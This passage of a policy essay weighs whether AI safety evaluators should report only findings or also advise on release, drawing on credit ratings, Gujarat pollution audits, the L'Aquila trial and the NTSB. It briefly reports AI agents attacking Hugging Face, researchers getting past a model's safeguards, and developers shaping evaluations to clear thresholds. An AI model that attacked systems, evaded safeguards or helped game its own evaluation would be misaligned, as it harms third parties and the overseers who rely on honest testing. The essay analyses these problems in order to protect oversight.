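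An agency that fears losing the business may also raise its grade to please the issuer. Researchers call this catering. Eric Kolchinsky, who ran the Moody's unit that rated CDOs backed by subprime mortgages, testified that he managed to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Mark Froeba, another former Moody's manager, testified that analysts' greatest fear in 1997 was giving a wrong rating, and that by 2007 it was being blamed for losing business.

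These are former employees' recollections after a disaster, but studies of the ratings point the same way. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that agencies adjusted CDO ratings upward when a competitor used more lenient assumptions. There is also some evidence that issuers shopped for favourable ratings, as *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010) reports more downgrades among tranches that only S&P had rated. But more than 80 percent of tranches had ratings from two or three agencies, which left issuers limited room to hide an unfavourable opinion.

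Shopping for ratings is much harder with ordinary corporate bonds. Moody's and S&P rate almost all the taxable bonds that companies sell publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so a company can't suppress a bad rating by refusing to buy it. The arranger of a CDO could suppress one that way, because the agency needed private information that only the arranger had.

### The ratings of 2006

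In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to 9,029 mortgage securities worth a total of $869 billion, or more than 30 securities every working day. The commission's chairman, Phil Angelides, told the hearing that 83 percent of them were later downgraded.

A downgraded security can still repay everyone in full, so that figure doesn't mean that investors lost 83 percent of their money. It also doesn't show that Moody's knew better at the time. Warren Buffett, whose company was the largest shareholder in Moody's parent, testified that the whole American public had believed house prices couldn't fall dramatically. Federal regulators had missed the danger too. An honest agency with a bad forecast could have ended up downgrading just as many securities.

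Researchers needed to know what result an agency's own model had produced before the committee met to tell a bad forecast from an inflated grade. In the published version of the CDO study, Griffin and Tang (2012) had this information for 916 CDOs that one leading agency rated between 1997 and 2007. They compared the share of each deal that the model would have allowed as AAA with the share that got that rating.

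The 2009 draft gives the details. The committee's adjustment increased the AAA share in 84 percent of cases, and the average change was an extra 12.1 percentage points. The model's answer and the actual share had a correlation of only 0.49. The deals that looked worst to the model got the most help:

| | AAA share the model supported | Adjustment | Actual AAA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth of deals with the lowest model result | 42.6% | +26.8 points | 69.4% |
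| Fifth of deals with the highest model result | About 85% | About 0 | 85.3% |

For a $100 million deal in the first row, the model required $57.4 million of protection below the AAA tranche, but the actual deal had only $30.6 million.

Committees exist partly to consider things that a model leaves out, such as an unusually good manager or an insurance policy on the assets. Griffin and Tang checked for these and found that they didn't explain the adjustments. Deals with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later, which would be surprising if the committees were adding good private information. The pattern looks as if somebody started from the AAA tranche that the bank wanted to sell and worked backwards. But the study compares inputs with outputs, so it can't show what anyone on a committee was thinking.

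The agency also applied its own standard loosely. Before April 2007, 91.2 percent of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its AA standard for default risk. After allowing for both problems, Griffin and Tang calculated that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating, near the bottom of investment grade.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission criticised financial firms and rating agencies for trusting mathematical models and "replacing judgment in too many instances." Griffin and Tang's results suggest that, for these CDOs, following the model more closely would have helped. Both criticisms can be right, because a model can be too optimistic about house prices and a committee can then adjust its output to be even more optimistic.

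Two departments of the same rating agency had different financial incentives, so comparing them gives a cleaner test of the effect of incentives. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compared the division that rated new deals with the surveillance department that monitored them afterwards. The rating division made more favourable assumptions, and the deals for which it did so were more likely to be downgraded. Neither a change in the assets nor a long gap between the two reports explained the difference.

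### Competition and who pays

Before the crisis, many policymakers thought that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this on corporate bonds as Fitch grew from a minor agency into a serious rival to S&P and Moody's. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn could therefore compare how S&P's and Moody's ratings changed in industries with more and less competition.

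Ratings rose as competition between rating agencies increased. When Fitch's market share grew by a typical amount, about one firm in five was upgraded by one step. Ratings also became worse at predicting bond yields and defaults. In one test, the three-year default rate of speculative firms was 7.7 times that of investment-grade firms where competition was low, but only 2.2 times where it was high.

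Becker and Milbourn think that competition weakened the agencies' reason to protect their reputations. An agency gives up revenue today by being strict, and its reputation is worth less if rivals will take much of its future business anyway. They controlled for several other explanations, including the possibility that Fitch grew fastest where defaults were hard to predict, but their result is still disputed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined it with further controls for differences between industries and found no sign that Fitch's growth had inflated ratings.

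The obvious alternative to charging issuers is to charge investors, as the agency Egan-Jones does. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared its corporate ratings with those of three issuer-paid agencies and found that neither way of charging consistently produced better ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and either about as accurate or less accurate.

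Investors have their own interests. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, which investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. An insurer might welcome such an upgrade because it could then hold the bond with less capital. Fazeli blames the rules that depend on ratings, because those rules give someone a reason to want an inflated rating no matter who pays for it.

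An investor-paid agency may still be useful as a second opinion. A study summarised in CFA Institute's *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality* (2014) found that S&P's ratings of a firm responded more to changes in the firm's credit risk after Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, began to cover it.

### Liability for an opinion

For years the agencies argued in court that a rating is an opinion on a matter of public interest, and that the US Constitution protects it much as it protects a newspaper editorial. A federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument in 1999, after a Colorado school district sued Moody's over an unfavourable comment on its bonds. In 2009, a federal judge in New York rejected it for ratings that had gone only to a select group of investors.

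The Justice Department took a different approach when it sued S&P in 2013. It alleged that S&P had committed fraud by promising objective ratings while letting business concerns affect them. Being wrong about mortgages would not have been fraud by itself. In 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia (Justice Department). A separate settlement with California's public pension fund cost it another $125 million, according to Davis Polk's *McGraw Hill and Standard & Poor’s landmark settlements*.

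S&P did not admit wrongdoing, but according to PBS it acknowledged that business concerns had partly shaped its rating models, and that it had kept issuing positive ratings while people inside the firm increasingly knew the mortgages were going bad. In January 2017 Moody's settled similar claims for almost $864 million. Because both companies settled, no court decided how far the protection for opinions covered their crisis-era ratings.

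These cases suggest that an evaluator's description of its process can create more legal risk than its conclusion. An AI evaluator that let the developer's sales team edit its report and then called the report independent would be in a similar position to S&P, even if the report never mentioned release.

Congress tried to make the agencies more directly liable through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Until then, issuers could quote ratings in the official documents for a bond sale without exposing the agency to the liability that other quoted experts face. The Act ended this exemption, and the agencies refused to let issuers quote them. SEC rules required the documents for some asset-backed securities to include ratings, so new sales of those securities stalled, and the SEC quickly stopped enforcing the requirement. An evaluator that doesn't want to be liable for a decision can withdraw its opinion,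 which may hurt people who had a legitimate use for it.

### Taking ratings out of the rules

Section 939A of Dodd-Frank also required federal agencies to find where their rules relied on credit ratings and substitute other standards of creditworthiness. McDaniel supported reducing the use of ratings in regulation, one of the two reforms he told the commission he would welcome.

The Dodd-Frank section didn't cover state insurance regulators, private investment contracts or a fund's own guidelines, many of which still refer to ratings. The act also did little to change the conflict of interest that arises when issuers pay for their own ratings, as Insurance Journal (2011) noted when a Senate panel called for stronger reforms. The panel wanted the SEC to rank the agencies by the accuracy of their ratings.

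Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found that after the Act, the agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and their downgrades were less informative to investors. The agencies seem to have become more anxious to avoid blame but no more accurate. The evidence on government bonds is somewhat more encouraging. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, which covers 2000 to 2016, finds that pressure from regulators weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win market share.

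Neither study isolates the effect of section 939A, because federal agencies rewrote their rules over several years, while other parts of the Act and the economy were changing too. It is therefore hard to tell whether investors stopped depending on ratings after agencies removed them from regulations.

### An AI grade with consequences

Suppose an AI evaluator grades models from 1, the safest, to 5, and never advises anyone on release. An insurer then starts covering only companies that use models graded 1 or 2, and a large hospital chain adopts the same limit for its purchases. The next model is on the border between 2 and 3. Even if the evaluator's mandate is only to report findings, its grade will affect whether the hospitals may buy the model, so the developer has a reason to argue about every test.

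This doesn't mean the evaluator should start making recommendations. Adding "buy" recommendations to Moody's AAA ratings would hardly have reduced the harm they did. But an evaluator can make its work harder to misuse by publishing the underlying results and their uncertainty instead of a single grade. An insurer could still build a rule around one number, but the insurer, not the evaluator, would have to choose and defend that number.

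AI evaluators are not yet in the position of the rating agencies. METR and Apollo Research don't issue letter grades, and the EU's Code of Practice expects developers to use outside evaluators but doesn't require any particular result. A phrase like METR's "low" risk could still come to work like a grade if enough insurers or customers asked for it. Credit ratings were sold for more than 20 years before bank regulators wrote them into rules.

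The comparison is less exact because there are so few AI developers. Rating agencies cover thousands of companies and can usually annoy one without much harm. An AI evaluator that loses access to OpenAI or Anthropic loses much of what it hoped to study, even if, like METR, it takes no payment. But few organisations can do this work, so a developer has less opportunity to choose a lenient one. Becker and Milbourn's warning about competition also may not apply, because it assumes that agencies protect their reputations to earn future profits.

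Evaluators' access to AI models works much as rating agencies' access to securities did. A closed model resembles a CDO, because an evaluator needs the developer's help to examine it properly and the developer can refuse. A model with published weights is more like a corporate bond, because the developer can't prevent an unwelcome evaluation.

The biggest difference between credit ratings and frontier model evaluations is the record of outcomes. Griffin and Tang could expose the adjustments because they had 916 deals with known outcomes. Even so, feedback on ratings is slow, since many bonds get their first rating 10 or 20 years before they mature. There are far fewer frontier models than bonds, and the harms that worry people most may never have happened before.

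Suppose an evaluator rates 20 models a year "low risk", meaning that each has at most a 1 percent chance of causing severe harm, when the true chance is 5 percent. If the models' risks are independent, there is a 36 percent chance that none of the 20 causes severe harm, in which case the evaluator's record would look perfect. A clean record would become surprising only after about 60 models, and by then the early models would be weak evidence about the latest ones.

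Some claims about AI models can be tested much sooner than credit ratings can. A bad mortgage rating could go unnoticed for years, but Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch. Evaluators could therefore build a track record on safeguards fairly quickly. Their judgments about catastrophic risk would be much harder to check, and a good record on safeguards would be only weak evidence that those judgments were sound.

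## Which arrangement better protects evaluators from pressure and capture?

Banks pressed rating agencies for better grades even though the agencies never advised anyone to buy. Limiting evaluators to reporting findings therefore can't protect them from pressure by itself. It might still leave them under less pressure than requiring them to recommend for or against release, but there is also a good argument that it makes the problem worse.

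### Two arguments about pressure

The argument for reporting only findings is that a recommendation raises the stakes of every test. It assumes that a developer or government has more to lose by ignoring advice against release than by ignoring a bad test result, that it can influence who does the testing or what they write, and that it uses that influence more when it has more to lose. If so, developers will look for lenient evaluators, as bond issuers did, or cut off the strict ones. A government that wants a launch to go ahead will pressure its own institute, as critics of the White House's closer ties to CAISI fear.

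This argument would gain support if evaluators who advised against a release lost access more often than evaluators who reported equally bad results without giving advice. There is only about one public case. Apollo Research advised against deploying an early Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic still let it test Claude Sonnet 4.5 a few months later. Apollo had less than a week for testing, but so did UK AISI, which had given no such advice in public. This case counts slightly against the argument, though Anthropic largely agreed with Apollo about the problem and lost little by taking its advice.

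The case for recommendations is that they are harder to soften or quote selectively than findings. A developer can ask for a gentler word or an extra caveat in a long report, and few readers will notice. A sentence like "We advise against release" is harder to change quietly. This argument assumes that outsiders expect a recommendation every time and so would notice a missing one, that the evaluator can publish it without permission, and that the pressure comes after the evaluator has decided what to recommend. Credit ratings are a reason to doubt the last assumption, because an AAA grade looked the same whether or not a committee had inflated it. Researchers could study whether reports are softened by comparing evaluators' first drafts with the published versions.

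Both arguments can be right. Suppose a delay costs a developer $100 million, and the developer can always get an unfavourable report changed but loses $60 million if the public finds out.

| | Chance the report causes a delay | Expected saving from changing it | Chance of exposure | Expected cost of exposure | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | 10% | $10m | 5% | $3m | $7m |
| Recommendation | 40% | $40m | 50% | $30m | $10m |
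| Finding that triggers an automatic delay | 100% | $100m | 5% | $3m | $97m |

With these invented numbers, the developer gains slightly more by pressing for a change to a recommendation. If the chance of exposure were 70 percent, it would lose $2 million by trying. The third row, where a rule delays the launch if a score is above some threshold, is much worse than the other two. The finding then has the stakes of a binding order, but changing it is as easy to hide as changing any other technical detail.

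### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat were in roughly that position. Since 1996, the state has required many of its more polluting factories to commission a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution on three visits and sent the readings to the state regulator. Auditors also suggested pollution controls, but they didn't tell the regulator whom to punish. The law set a limit for each pollutant.

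As safeguards, the rules barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 for a typical textile plant. At the lower price, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

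Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, left 240 under the old rules, and put a randomly chosen 233 under new ones:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
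2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the re-checks earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges re-check some factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these factories met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, and 73 percent of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. In the re-checks, only 19 percent of factories fell in that range and 59 percent exceeded the limit. If the auditors' readings had clustered there because factories cleaned up only as much as the law required, the re-checks would have shown the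 same cluster.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 percent but didn't end them. Under the new rules, 39 percent of auditors' particle readings still fell in the narrow band, compared with 14 percent of the re-checks. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement can't have come only from attracting more honest firms.

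The factories also became cleaner. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group explain part of this drop, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the worst polluters, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's focus on extreme violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 and costs of $1,300 per factory.

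The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. Re-checks alone would leave factories free to hire a lenient auditor, and auditors who got higher pay without re-checks could keep the extra money or share it with the client. The experiment lasted only two years, and the re-checkers might have colluded with auditors too if it had run longer.

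These auditors' work was corrupted even though nobody asked them for a recommendation. The limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, so a factory passed with a reading of 140 and failed with 160, whether or not the auditor recommended anything. The experiment didn't compare findings with recommendations, and auditors who had to advise on closing factories might have come under even more pressure. But it shows that a findings-only mandate offers little protection when the findings are judged against a threshold and the party under test chooses the tester.

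### Thresholds and access in AI testing

AI developers' safety policies contain thresholds too. In the earlier hacking example, the evaluator counted 21 successes after disqualifying nine. If 20 or more successes delayed the launch, the developer would only have to get the evaluator to disqualify two more, and it might have a fair case for one of them.

Researchers could look for AI scores that cluster just below a threshold, but ten frontier models a year would be too few to show a cluster, whereas researchers in Gujarat had thousands of readings. Retesting an AI model should be technically easier than retesting a chimney's emissions, because a stored copy of the model stays the same between tests, but the second tester would still need the developer to provide that copy.

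Developers can also affect findings by deciding what evaluators see. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's summary, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), says that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. But Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes under the same title that OpenAI had already defined the period in scope as 7 to 13 July.

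Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, complained about this in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, citing a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the investigation's terms, provided data on only one week and limited other access. Other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. They suggested that OpenAI knew about the site by June, in which case much of that activity came before the week the investigators examined.

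The choice of week may have an innocent explanation, since that week covers the attack itself. Still, a developer can affect a report's findings without editing the report, by choosing the dates the data covers. Asking METR for a recommendation would not have helped, because METR would have based it on the same week of data.

METR did this work without payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, but it would still need OpenAI's permission to study the next incident there.

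### Evaluators and the campaign for evaluation

Evaluators who don't take developers' money need other funders. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht worries that many prominent evaluation organisations share funders with policy groups that campaign for governments to rely on evaluations. Opponents can then say that the campaigners are creating work for their sister organisations. His example is Dan Hendrycks, who was involved both in drafting SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and in Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Leicht thinks this overlap arguably reduced political support before it ended.

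Leicht wants to separate evaluation services from advocacy for them. Evaluators would become ordinary for-profit companies with less of a mission. Bodies with no stake in the industry, such as government institutes and civil society groups, would hire them and decide what they test. Who hires the evaluators and chooses the tests matters more than whether the evaluators are for-profit. For-profit evaluators hired by developers would have the rating agencies' old conflict of interest. Having a government institute hire them would be more like the central pool in Gujarat, though the evaluators would then want to please the institute.

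His proposal doesn't rule out advice about particular models, which is different from lobbying for a law that makes everyone buy tests. But the two can overlap, because an evaluator that sells tests is recommending its own product when it recommends a delay "until further testing." Reporting a finding without a recommendation avoids this problem.

Leicht thinks evaluations should lead to clear recommendations, ranging from no release to unrestricted release. He argues that when alarming results never affect a launch, everyone gets used to ignoring them. Clear recommendations would also let people check later whether a warning had been a false alarm. He doesn't think the recommendations have to come from the evaluators, and suggests that some neutral process could combine their results.

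That would spare evaluators from choosing a risk threshold, but it might not relieve much of the pressure on them. Once a developer knows which results lead the neutral body to say no, it has a reason to argue about those results, as the factories in Gujarat did. Developers won't always push for lenient findings, though. Leicht points out that they sometimes like frightening results, because a model that could help with a cyberattack sounds impressive to investors.

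### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators' staff may also hope to work for developers one day. Jasmine Wang led a team at UK AISI before returning to OpenAI in 2025, and Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research before joining OpenAI. OpenAI dismissed both, along with Tomek Korbak, in a case that became public on 1 October 2026. The dispute over the reasons is partly about what employees may tell evaluators.

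Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), he says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Wang says her case concerned an executive's email account that OpenAI had given her access to for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove that access, but it hadn't done so.

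In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that they acted within the scope of their jobs and the norms of the time. They say OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the work.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of violations, and it didn't link the firings to METR. It told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, so some of the alleged mishandling could have involved METR. OpenAI has not published specifics, and METR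 declined to comment.

The two accounts don't entirely contradict each other. If an employee broke a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something it needed to know, both sides could describe the same conversation truthfully. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened here.

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end METR's work or narrow outsiders' access. METR's work continued, as it was one of the four evaluators OpenAI admitted in November, though critics consider the access too narrow. The effect on OpenAI's remaining staff is harder to see. Employees who don't know which conversation OpenAI fired Korbak for may tell evaluators less, even if the company had good grounds. METR had been investigating an incident, not advising on a release, so limiting it to reporting findings wouldn't have kept it out of this dispute.

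### Which protections suit which mandate?

The main proposals for protecting evaluators don't all work equally well for findings and recommendations:

| Remedy | Works better for |
|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Both about equally |
| Assigned evaluators | Findings |
| Random re-checks | Findings |
| Guaranteed access | Both about equally |
| Publication rights | Recommendations |
| Fixed terms | Both, perhaps recommendations slightly more |

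**Pooled funding** pays evaluators the same whatever they write. It would help for-profit evaluators more than METR. Whoever runs the pool also gains influence. The researchers who ran it in Gujarat had no stake in the factories. But a government that wanted fast AI growth might prefer reassuring evaluators, and safety donors might prefer worried ones.

Assigning evaluators would stop developers from choosing lenient ones, but any recommendation could then depend on which evaluator was assigned. Suppose three evaluators agree that a model has a 2 percent chance of causing severe harm, and their risk thresholds are 1, 3 and 5 percent. All three would report the same finding, but only the first would advise against release. A developer that could choose would avoid that evaluator, while one assigned an evaluator at random would have a one in three chance of unfavourable advice, only because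 the evaluators' thresholds differ. A common published threshold would solve this, but it may be hard to agree on one.

Assigning evaluators is also harder when there are few of them. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a handful of organisations can test frontier models, and each has its own specialities. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments seem right for embedded evaluators too.

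The strongest reason to prefer findings is that they can be re-checked at random. If an evaluator skews 10 results and a second team repeats a random 20 percent of all tests, the second team has an 89 percent chance of repeating at least one of the skewed ones. A recommendation can't be re-checked this way, because a team that disagreed with it might have found an error or might just have a different risk threshold.

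**Guaranteed access**, by law or by a contract the developer can't cancel, would remove the developer's most powerful threat whether or not the evaluator makes recommendations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators need to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. A reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted access like that of the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and a law to compel it after serious incidents if companies refuse. Such a law would also have to protect employees who speak to evaluators, because interviews would reveal little if staff were afraid to answer.

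Recommendations are easier to publish than detailed findings. Findings may contain trade secrets or help attackers, so developers can have a legitimate reason to ask for redactions. "We advise against release" reveals no such details, so a contract could let the evaluator publish it the same day, and a developer would struggle to justify blocking it. Readers still couldn't check the advice without the evidence. An evaluator that only reports findings could get a similar benefit from the right to say that it has found something serious but can't yet publish the details.

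**Fixed terms** can mean a limit on how long an evaluator stays or a guarantee that nobody can remove it early. Gujarat's old three-year limit didn't prevent widespread false reporting, because a reputation for leniency was just as useful for winning the next client. A guarantee against early removal might do more, especially for an evaluator that has just given unwelcome advice. OpenAI's arrangements with Transluce and Apollo last only weeks or months, so both evaluators will soon need the company's agreement to continue. A single term of several years with no renewal would remove that reason to please the company, but it would also mean replacing evaluators just as they had learned how the company works.

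Findings are easier to protect than recommendations if an independent body assigns the evaluators and has others repeat some of their tests. Most frontier testing doesn't work this way yet. Where the developer picks its evaluators and can redact their reports, evaluators may be better protected by the right to publish one plain sentence about release, provided they publish one for every model they test. If an evaluator comments on release only when it is worried, a developer can persuade it to say nothing, and nobody outside will notice.

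## Who answers for a release that goes wrong?

An evaluator that comments on every release may be harder to silence, but the developer can also cite those comments if a release goes badly. If criminals used a new model to shut down a hospital's computers, patients, courts and politicians would want to know who decided the model was fit to release, and why.

### Dividing the responsibility

| | Findings only | Recommendation the developer may reject | Binding verdict |
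|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes reasons | The evaluator for its methods, the developer for the release | The evaluator for its advice as well, the developer for following or rejecting it | The body that issued the verdict |
| Who might face a lawsuit or dismissal | The developer and its executives | Mainly the developer and its executives, possibly the evaluator | The officials responsible, and the developer if approval is no defence in law |
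| Who can plausibly blame someone else | The developer, if the testers found nothing alarming | The developer, if it followed the advice | The developer, because a regulator approved the model |

An evaluator's advice against release makes it clearer who is accountable if the release goes wrong, while advice in favour makes it less clear. If the developer went ahead against the evaluator's advice, it can't blame the evaluator, and the hospital's lawyers have a document showing that the developer had been warned. If the evaluator advised in favour, the two share the blame, at least in public.

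An evaluator could try to avoid blurring responsibility by speaking only when it opposes a release, but readers would then take its silence as approval. It could write, "We do not advise against release, and this is not an endorsement," but the developer's press office would probably quote only the first half.

Letting victims sue evaluators would give them a reason to be careful, but it might also lead them to advise against almost every release or stop publishing. When the law made credit rating agencies more liable, they stopped letting issuers quote their ratings. Making evaluators liable for dishonest or reckless reports, but not for honest mistakes, seems a better compromise.

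A binding verdict makes it easy to name the person who decided, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will explain the reasoning. Lutnick signed the order that took Fable 5 offline. When asked about the analysis behind it, his export control chief referred the question to another part of the department.

### Who has a mandate to weigh the risks?

The democratic argument for reporting only findings is that evaluators have no public mandate to decide which risks other people should bear. A release can help millions of users and endanger people who never agreed to it, so somebody has to decide how much danger the benefits justify. Voters can remove a government that decides badly, and courts can check whether a regulator kept within the law. METR and Apollo Research are unelected, and when their staff advise against a release, they apply a risk threshold that the public didn't choose and can't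 change. UK AISI belongs to an elected government, but that government tasked it with testing models, not deciding which risks the country should take.

This argument would be strong if the findings went to a parliament or a regulator with the power to act. Usually they go to the developer, which has no public mandate either and makes money from the release. In the earlier example, severe harm would cost people outside the company $800 billion. At a 3 percent risk, the release imposes an expected cost on them of 0.03 × $800 billion = $24 billion, which the developer's calculation leaves out. If the evaluator makes no recommendation about release, only the developer weighs the risks against the benefits, and it ignores most of the harm.

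That reply doesn't give the evaluator a mandate, but advising requires much less authority than deciding. Newspapers and trade unions often tell companies what to do, though nobody elected them. The legitimacy objection is stronger when the recipient, such as a minister with no technical staff, can't realistically refuse the advice.

An evaluator can also use a threshold from a statute or from the developer's own safety policy, as METR did with Anthropic's. Or it could send its findings to both the developer and a public body, so that somebody with a mandate at least sees them before launch.

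### The L'Aquila earthquake

Italian courts spent years on a disaster in which nobody had settled beforehand who would advise, who would decide and who would inform the public. By March 2009, small earthquakes had shaken the area around L'Aquila, in central Italy, for months, and a local amateur's predictions of a bigger one had added to the alarm. Imperiale and Vanclay (2019), in *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk*, used the court records to reconstruct what happened next.

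On 30 March, Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, telephoned a regional official, Daniela Stati. He told her he was sending the country's best experts to L'Aquila as "more of a media move", because "we want to reassure and calm people". He also told her the experts would say that a hundred small tremors release energy and so prevent a big one.

Six scientists met for an hour the next evening with Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, and local officials. The scientists agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that stronger tremors were unlikely. One, Franco Barberi, added that L'Aquila would have a big earthquake sooner or later, and that the only defence was stronger buildings and better planning. Stati thanked them for statements that would let her reassure the public.

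A press conference followed, but the media broadcast a television interview with De Bernardinis instead. Scientific American's *California Seismologist Testifies against Scientists in Italy Quake Manslaughter Trial* quotes him as saying, "The scientific community tells me there is no danger". He reasoned that the tremors were discharging energy, which most seismologists consider incorrect. He also suggested that people relax with a glass of Montepulciano. Scientific American places his remark after the meeting, but Imperiale and Vanclay report that he gave the interview earlier that day, which would mean he cited the scientists before they had met.

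At 3:32 am on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck the city and killed 309 people.

Prosecutors charged the six scientists and De Bernardinis together. The accusation was that they had assessed the risk carelessly and given false reassurance that persuaded people to stay in their homes, not that they had failed to predict the earthquake. In October 2012 Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Physics World reports that he criticised their "conscious and uncritical" participation in a "media operation" that Bertolaso had ordered.

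In November 2014 an appeal court cleared the scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. It convicted him over 13 deaths and acquitted him over another 16, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. Italy's highest court upheld the ruling a year later.

The courts disagreed mainly about what the scientists' job had been. Billi held that they shared the department's duty to prevent harm and inform the public. He thought they should have considered the area's weak buildings and corrected anything misleading that officials said. The appeal court held that the scientists were only advising the department, which alone was responsible for what the public heard. It also ruled that the gathering had not been an official meeting of the national risk committee, because the organisers hadn't followed the normal procedure and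 too few members had come. No regulation specified what a proper risk assessment had to contain.

Almost everyone involved could say that someone else was responsible. The scientists could say they had only given technical advice, and De Bernardinis could say he was passing on their views. A judge acquitted Bertolaso in a separate case but accepted that he had inspired the meeting (AGI (2016)). In a civil case over the deaths of seven students, an appeal court cleared the prime minister's office and described the students' own behaviour as incautious, according to Il Sussidiario's *Sentenza choc terremoto L'Aquila*.

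Imperiale and Vanclay blame vague Italian regulations for the scientists' acquittal and call the meeting a "political stunt". Most academic commentators sympathised with the scientists. The appeal court's division of duties seems fair to scientists who didn't know how officials would use the meeting. The court found no proof that they knew of any plan for a public statement, but two of them phoned Bertolaso that night, and each told him that the meeting "went as instructed".

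The scientists gave only a technical assessment and were still put on trial. De Bernardinis told the public there was "no danger" and cited scientists who at most thought a stronger earthquake unlikely. An AI evaluator faces the same risk if it writes "we found no evidence of sabotage" and the developer announces that outside experts consider the model safe. A short public statement from the scientists themselves, including Barberi's warning, would have informed residents better and made it much clearer who had said what.

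The convictions prompted members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, to propose a study of scientific advisers' responsibilities and liability (Sgard (2014)). The OECD now recommends separating advice from decisions and defining everyone's legal role and potential liability in advance. In a 2015 report, which Piotrowski quotes, the OECD observed that advisory bodies usually think their role ends once they have given advice, and speak up afterwards only "when the advice is misinterpreted". The L'Aquila scientists apparently didn't speak up even when their advice was misinterpreted.

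### The National Transportation Safety Board

For transport accidents, the United States settled the roles in advance. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and major railway, road, ship and pipeline accidents. It began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, and the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 made it independent. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) states that the board can't regulate transport or start enforcement action. The board publishes findings, determines a probable cause and recommends changes.

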